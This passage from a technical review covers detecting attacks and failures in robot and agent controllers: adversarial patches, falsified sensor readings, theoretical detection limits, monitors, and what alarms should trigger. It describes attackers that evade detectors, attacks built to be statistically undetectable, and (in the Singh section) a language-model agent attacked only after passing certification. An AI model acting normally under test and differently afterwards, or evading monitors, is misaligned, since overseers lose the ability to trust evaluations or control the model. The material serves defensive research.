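The best recent error rates come from a detector with a second source of information. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, study printed patches that make a robot fail when they appear in the camera's view. A robot's joint sensors show where its arm is, so with a calibrated camera the detector can calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It also finds the image regions whose features resemble a robot, by comparing Mahalanobis distances to typical robot and background features. The score is

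z = √(Σₖ wₖdₖ²),

where wₖ is region k's share of the robot-like evidence and dₖ is its distance from the arm's expected position. If 90% of the evidence lies on the arm and 10% lies on a patch ten regions away, the score is √(0.1 × 100) = 3.2.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold without attack data, by adding patches of random noise to normal images and choosing a threshold at which fewer than 5% of those images raised an alarm. On OpenVLA, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked frames and flagged 1.7% of normal frames. On π0, it caught 93.8% and flagged 0.9%. These rates are per frame, not per run. The π0 detection rate includes attacks that did little harm. Under one of them, the robot succeeded in 97% of runs in one group of tasks, compared with 95% without an attack.

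The second source helps most when the altered image looks natural. With a second robot arm inserted into the picture, the AUROC was 0.974 on OpenVLA, compared with 0.781 for a detector based on the distance to familiar features. On π0 the figures were 0.950 and 0.713. The distance detector scored 0.998 or higher on the printed patches for π0, which looked irregular.

On a real arm, the detector raised an alarm in all 20 attacked trials, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% per trial. There is no matching false-alarm rate for normal trials on that arm.

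Attackers who knew the score exactly could lower it, but their patches then became less effective and eventually did no more harm than random noise. Wang and colleagues tested this with one type of attack on one model and one group of tasks. They also point out that their score would miss an attack that changed how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the robot. An alarm doesn't prove an attack, because the score also rises if someone knocks the camera out of position.

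### TD errors under fabricated readings

An attacker who controls the sensor connection can replace the readings altogether. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses an attacker who watches a system, learns a model P̂ of its dynamics, and sends the controller readings generated by that model. The defender has only a learned Q-function with error at most ε.

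Their detector averages the TD errors separately for each pair of state and action. In normal operation, every average eventually settles within (1 + γ)ε of zero, so an average outside that range raises an alarm. Fabricated readings shift the average, up to its sign, by

Σ_s′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

If this shift exceeds 2(1 + γ)ε for every pair, the probability that the detector eventually catches the attack without false alarms approaches 1. This condition is hard to meet. With a discount of 0.99 and a critic whose estimates are wrong by up to 10 points, the shift must exceed about 40 points, when an entire lander flight earns about 230.

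As with faults, the shift is zero if the attacker's model is wrong only about which of several equally valuable states comes next.

Rani and Franceschetti tested the detector on a random walk over 11 positions, with a discount of 0.4. It worked as predicted when the defender had trained on five times as much data as the attacker. In further simulations, the amount of data the defender needed grew in proportion to the attacker's. The theory applies to very long observation periods, so it gives no false-alarm rate or detection delay for a run of fixed length. It also requires many visits to the same state and action, which a controller with continuous readings never makes.

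### A limit on every test

Some alterations are hard to detect by any method. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of whole observation sequences in normal operation, and P₁ their distribution under an attack. Any test amounts to a set A of sequences that raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate per sequence is α = P₀(A), and its miss rate per sequence is β = 1 − P₁(A). Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − [P₁(A) − P₀(A)].

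The total variation distance between the two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. The bracket can't exceed it, so

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

If the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate must miss at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 85% of attacked sequences. Raising alarms at random on 5% of sequences would miss 95%, so even the best possible test detects at most 10 percentage points more. Its AUROC over whole sequences can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, or 0.595. Randomizing the test doesn't help, since it only averages over several sets A.

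Longer observation can increase the distance. Suppose an alteration shifts a Gaussian reading by a tenth of its standard deviation. For one reading, the distance is 0.04, and the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 94% of alterations. Over 500 independent readings with the same shift, the distance is 0.74, and the best test at the same false-alarm rate misses 28%. A detector that combines many readings can therefore catch a weak but persistent alteration, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

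The same limit applies to natural faults, such as the late readings that Mittag and colleagues simulated. For most faults and attacks nobody knows the distance, so the inequality can seldom predict a high miss rate, though it can explain one.

*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) uses a related limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. If that divergence is 0.02, the total variation distance is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1, which gives the same 85% miss rate.

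Experiments on four simulated control tasks, including CartPole and HalfCheetah, compared earlier kinds of attack with attacks trained to keep the observations statistically close to normal. The controller used PEDM to detect attacks, followed by a CUSUM rule tuned to a false-alarm rate of 3%. This combination caught the earlier kinds almost every time but rarely caught the others. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks showed the same pattern.

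Staying close to normal limits the damage an attacker can do. In a one-step example, the controller earns 1 on average without an attack, 0 under the most harmful attack, and 1/6 under an attack that leaves the distribution of observations exactly unchanged. So an attack that no test of the observations can detect may still do most of the possible damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software detection may not be enough and that the sensor connections need protection.

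### Why a value estimate adds no information

A critic computes its value estimates from the observations, so any alarm rule based on those estimates is also a rule based on the observations. A rule that raises an alarm for a set B of value sequences does so for exactly the observation sequences that the critic maps into B. The distance between normal and attacked value sequences therefore can't exceed the distance between the observation sequences. The same holds for disagreement among critics if the detector that reads the whole observation sequence also has the actions.

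The distance often shrinks because a critic maps many observations to the same number. Suppose the lander starts to the left or right of the pad with equal probability, and both positions have a value of 41. An attacker alters the input so that every starting position appears as "left". Over ten flights, the distance between the normal and altered sequences of positions is 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 0.999, so a test that uses the positions can detect the change almost perfectly. The starting value is 41 in every flight with or without the attack, so the distance between the sequences of values is zero.

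This comparison is between the best possible tests of each kind. A density model trained on camera images can still do worse than a critic because it has far more to learn, as suggested by the flows that assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to their own training data. The TD error can also add information if the reward comes from an independent sensor, since the observations then don't determine the reward.

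### Assurance against an adversary that waits

An attacker can also behave normally throughout a safety test and act afterwards. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses tests that record whether a harmful event occurs in each trial and certify the system once there is strong enough evidence that such events are rare. If the attacker is inactive during the test, the evaluator's observations have the same distribution as they would for a safe system (a total variation distance of zero), so no test can distinguish the two.

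Suppose a certificate permits H further episodes without inspection. If an unattacked system has an event rate of p and passes with probability c, and an active attack raises the rate to v, the expected number of extra events is

H · (v − p) · c.

With p = 0.1, v = 0.6 and c = 0.95, there are 475 extra events in 1,000 episodes. A stricter test doesn't lower this number unless it also fails more unattacked systems. The certificate may be valid, but it covers only behaviour during the test.

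Singh checked this with a language-model agent that handles simulated banking tasks. After each of 48 certified histories, the agent continued both with and without an attack. It violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 completed tasks without it.

Continued monitoring gives a stronger guarantee. Singh's monitor records events, combines the evidence for many possible event rates above a reference rate p₀, and permanently stops the system when the combined evidence reaches 1/α. In normal operation the expected evidence never exceeds 1, so the probability of a false stop during the whole deployment is at most α, however often the monitor checks. The guarantee holds even if episodes aren't independent, provided the normal event rate stays at or below p₀.

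The monitor also limits the number of events above the reference rate. For a deployment of H episodes, with H at least 8, the excess is at most

√(½H[ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1.

With p₀ = 0.225 and α = 5%, this allows about 22 excess events in 100 episodes and 257 in 10,000, so the tolerated share falls from 22% to 2.6%. The bound holds even if the attacker knows the rule and watches the evidence accumulate. An attacker who causes few recorded events can still remain undetected, so the bound is consistent with the limit on detection.

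In 48 simulated deployments of 24 tasks each, such an attacker caused an average of 12.00 violations without monitoring and 3.81 with it. The monitor stopped 45 of the deployments, which reduced the average number of tasks carried out to 12.21, so violations per completed task fell less steeply, from 0.50 to 0.31. The monitor made no false stops in 48 runs without an attack, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6% per run.

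These experiments used language-model agents, so they don't measure how well a detector recognises altered observations. The guarantee also allows some harm. If the true normal rate is 0.1 and the reference is 0.225, an attacker can add 125 events per 1,000 episodes before any count as excess, and even one event may do irreversible harm. The monitor also needs truthful outcome records, so an attacker who can falsify readings from the sensors that record failures can defeat it.

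## What an alarm triggers and whether it helps

Singh's monitor permanently stops the system after an alarm. A robot can also hand control to a person, switch to a simpler controller, compute a new plan, or go back and retry. Each response works only if the alarm comes early enough, so an alarm can count as a detection but come too late to prevent a failure.

### How much warning each response needs

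How early an alarm must come depends on the response it triggers. A slow robot arm can stop almost at once, but a car needs its braking distance, and a lander in flight can't stop at all. A simpler controller can take over within a step, but only from a state it can handle. A new plan takes time to compute, and the robot usually follows the old one meanwhile. A person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and reach the controls. A retry can begin even after a failure, if nothing has broken and time remains. UARL's check before deployment needs no lead time, since a rejected policy only needs more training.

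If the moon lander's main engine loses half its power, each step of thrust slows the fall by 0.01 instead of 0.04. Stopping a fall at a speed of 0.3 then takes 30 steps instead of eight. If the policy starts braking ten steps before touchdown, the fault doesn't show until then. A dynamics model could raise the alarm one step later, which is an excellent detection delay, but the lander would still hit the ground too fast. A short test burn higher up would have revealed the fault in time.

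Detectors for robot policies often warn late. In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) timed the first alarm in failed runs of long simulated tasks, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run. With the policy OpenVLA, random network distillation raised its alarm 60% of the way through on average, and logpZO and FIPER did so at 81%. With π0, all three detectors averaged between 41% and 52%. Whether those alarms left time to act depends on the response, which these figures don't cover.

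### The false-alarm rate at which monitoring stops paying

Let p be the share of runs that would fail, d the share of those that trigger an alarm, and f the false-alarm rate per successful run. Let B be the average harm avoided per true alarm, after subtracting the cost of the response, and K the cost of a false alarm. Monitoring pays if p·d·B is greater than (1 − p)·f·K, that is, if

f < [p / (1 − p)] · dB / K.

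With invented amounts and a detector that catches 80% of failures, the limits are:

| Case | Runs that fail | Harm avoided per true alarm | Cost per false alarm | Break-even false-alarm rate per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100 | $100 | $20 | 4.0% |
| Three-quarters of true alarms come too late | 1 in 100 | $25 | $20 | 1.0% |
| Failures are rarer | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $20 | 0.4% |
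| Failures are rare but very costly | 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $20 | 40% |

A detector can therefore be worth running even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the earlier base-rate example, where about 2% of alarms were true, the detector is worth running if a true alarm prevents at least 53 times as much loss as a false alarm causes.

K is easy to underestimate. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* that an unnecessary request may distract a surgeon from another patient or robot and cause a failure there.

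### RESCUE

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured what would have happened with and without an intervention. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated manipulation tasks and saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every eight or ten steps. From a saved state, they let the policy continue either directly or after a fixed recovery script, in which the arm freezes, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, and then retracts. They repeated each option at least four times with small random disturbances. They ran 1,562 original episodes, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 continuations.

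A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success within the time left was at least 50%. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Only 14 of those runs contained a state that was recoverable by simply continuing, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. With the script, 33 runs contained a recoverable state, and the last one typically came at step 64. So the same alarm could come too late for one response but in time for another. The script didn't always help. With π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable either way, and when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, fewer failures were recoverable with the script than by continuing.

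To judge whether an alarm was worth acting on, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues first assumed that it stops the run, resets the scene and starts again. They expressed every cost in resets and priced time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. One of their monitors, which needs no failed runs for its score, counts the steps since the gripper last moved by more than a centimetre. They set its threshold for false alarms in 5% of successful validation runs, and got these results on new runs:

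| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failed runs that trigger an alarm | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Average alarm in failed runs | step 133 of 220 | step 129 of 220 |
| False-alarm rate per successful run | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |

In 1,000 attempts with OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor would raise about 121 true alarms and 63 false ones. Each true alarm saves the 87 steps left before the time limit, equivalent to 0.09 resets, so together they save about 11 resets. Each false alarm adds a reset and a replacement attempt, equivalent to 1.24 resets, so together they add about 78. The net loss is 0.084 resets per completed task. Even a detector that recognised every failure at step zero would produce a net loss if it raised false alarms in more than 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs with OpenVLA-OFT, or 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5.

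The savings are small because every failure in these tests was a timeout that broke nothing, so an alarm could save only time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, and each true alarm prevented that damage, the progress monitor would break even at its measured false-alarm rate. The result is therefore a reason for caution about alarms where failures do little harm and resets take a long time, but it is weak evidence about a robot that might drop something fragile.

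### Better prediction without better outcomes

None of the monitors in *RESCUE* lowered the cost on the two main test sets, although most looked good by the usual measures. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, including the weakened controllers, 61 of 75 verdicts from five criteria based on detection and timing favoured the monitor, but none of the 15 cost comparisons with never intervening did.

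A monitor modelled on SAFE, and therefore trained on failed runs, passed every detection and timing criterion. But its threshold, also set for a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 26.5% of successful runs on new tasks. It added 0.50 resets per completed task, the most of any monitor on OpenVLA-OFT. A monitor based on disagreement among eight actions sampled from π0.5 flagged only 2.3% of successful runs. A perfect detector could break even at that false-alarm rate, but this monitor still led to slightly more resets per completed task than using no monitor. With OpenVLA-OFT, a timer that stopped every run at step 168 came closest to breaking even, adding 0.004 resets per completed task.

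Run length explains some of the contradiction, as it did in other robot tests. A score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. The progress monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but fell to 0.637 when Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered only an early part of each run.

Changing the response helped more than changing the threshold. Running the recovery script after an alarm, instead of resetting, cut the extra penalty by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise the penalty, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms. Monitoring helped in some tests of the weakened controllers, which failed more often. With these controllers, the SAFE-style monitor lowered the penalty in three of six evaluations, by at most 0.043 resets.

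### Retrying and replanning

A false alarm is less disruptive if the robot can back up a little instead of starting over. Zheng and colleagues do this when their plan-disagreement score crosses its threshold: the arms return to the joint positions recorded at the last completed stage, such as a secure grasp, and the policy makes a fresh plan. A vision-language model identifies these stages in the demonstrations beforehand.

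They tested this on six two-armed tasks, with 20 runs per task and condition. In the disturbed runs, a person moved objects until part of the task visibly failed. These are the average success rates:

| Detector and response | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Plan disagreement, return to a completed stage | 80.0% | 76.7% |
| FAIL-Detect score, return to a completed stage | 74.2% | 67.5% |
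| Plan disagreement, go back only until the score drops | 66.7% | 20.8% |

The last row uses the same detector as the second but shows almost none of the benefit, so where the robot returned to mattered more than which detector it used. In separate detection tests, the FAIL-Detect score flagged 34% of successful runs, while plan disagreement flagged about 2%. Even with that many false alarms, FAIL-Detect did better than having no monitor, presumably because an unnecessary return only wastes some time. The workspace had no obstacles, which made returning safe, and the disturbances didn't damage the objects.

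Plan disagreement caught 92% of failures in the detection tests, but only half of those in towel folding. Its threshold was set so that 0.1% of normal frames exceeded it. When the threshold was loosened to let 5% exceed it, the average of the detection and correct-acceptance rates fell from 0.95 to 0.51, so an engineer without failed runs to test against might easily have chosen a useless setting.

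Replanning when an alarm sounds needs to be compared with simply replanning more often. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in simulated kitchens. Replanning on a fixed schedule gave a success rate of 27.6% with 10.1 policy calls per episode, while replanning on alarms gave 31.5% with 10.0 calls. The complete system reached 36.1%, but the rest of that gain came from a better way of rewriting plans and from a memory of earlier stages. The system's risk score learns from labelled failures, so the 3.9-point difference between alarms and the fixed schedule estimates the benefit of a supervised alarm. In *RoboRecover* (2026), another simulation benchmark, returning to an earlier state and applying a short learned correction both worked better when a monitor decided when to use them.

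### Handing over to a person

Thompson and colleagues had a surgical robot move pieces of chicken and beef into a given shape, and measured disagreement among five networks that predict its next movement. High disagreement alone was a poor predictor of failure, but disagreement fell more sharply after the first step in successful trials than in failed ones. The system therefore asked for help when the drop was too small. Because the alarm comes so early, the surgeon has to do nearly the whole task. The researchers tuned the threshold for this drop on 30 trials with known outcomes, so the alarm was partly supervised.

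In 40 further trials, the robot alone would have failed 21 times. Using disagreement about position, it asked for help in 19 of those trials and in 4 of the 19 that it could have completed. A person finished every trial handed over, which raised the success rate from 47.5% to 95%. A person operating the robot throughout might have done at least as well, so the advantage of the combined system is that the robot completed 15 trials without help. On a new task with two arms, the same limit produced seven requests in ten trials when only one was necessary.

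*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) also decides when to give control back to the policy. Its monitor finds stored demonstrations with similar camera images and compares the actions recorded there with those the policy proposes. It hands control to the operator after two poor matches in a row and returns it after two good ones, with separate thresholds for handing over and returning control. The operator's control arms mirror the robot's movements throughout, so the operator can start correcting without first lining them up with the robot.

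In a box-opening task, Tang and Zhi moved the box by 5 cm in ten runs and left it in place in ten others. Their monitor called the operator in all ten disturbed runs, no later than three seconds after the failed grasp, and in none of the normal ones. Two earlier methods caught 40% and 80% of the failures but interrupted 80% and 90% of the normal runs. One of them also used the same threshold for handing control to the operator and for returning it to the controller, so control could return to the operator immediately. Zero false alarms in ten normal runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26% per run. The earlier methods also kept their original threshold rules, which may account for much of the difference.

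The handovers also produced training data. After two rounds of training on the operator's corrections, the policy's average success rate without help rose from 31% to 80% on seven tasks. When a person decided when to take over, the success rate rose to 69% and the operator spent more time. An alarm that comes too late to save one run can therefore still improve later ones.

### Robotaxis in regular service

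Robotaxis can ask remote staff for help, but their operators have published too little data to calculate a false-alarm or miss rate. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies told US Senator Ed Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo said it has about 70 such staff on duty for some 3,000 cars. They advise the cars rather than steer them, and Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company says it has never used remote driving to perform driving tasks.

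One person can cover 43 cars only if few of them need help at once. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and added to congestion. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that people had to move more than 60 stopped cars, some of which were blocking emergency crews. Some robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS points out, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Assigning the same penalty K to every false alarm doesn't account for this, because each stop does more harm when many cars stop together.

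Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those requests were unnecessary, and some may have come from ordinary driving rules rather than an anomaly detector. Austin has released a more informative figure for a different alarm, the emergency call that staff make when a passenger doesn't respond. The city recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and about 3% led to a hospital trip, according to the Los Angeles Times. Dispatchers still treat a call as a possible heart attack if staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, which is reasonable when missing a real emergency could be fatal.

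Evidence of misses comes from incidents in which cars kept driving. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 over how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where traffic was directed by hand. One car had tried to pass a police vehicle that was weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Like the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, such incidents alone don't give a miss rate. Even complete figures for robotaxis would not apply to warehouse robots or industrial plant, where the faults and the consequences of a stop are different.
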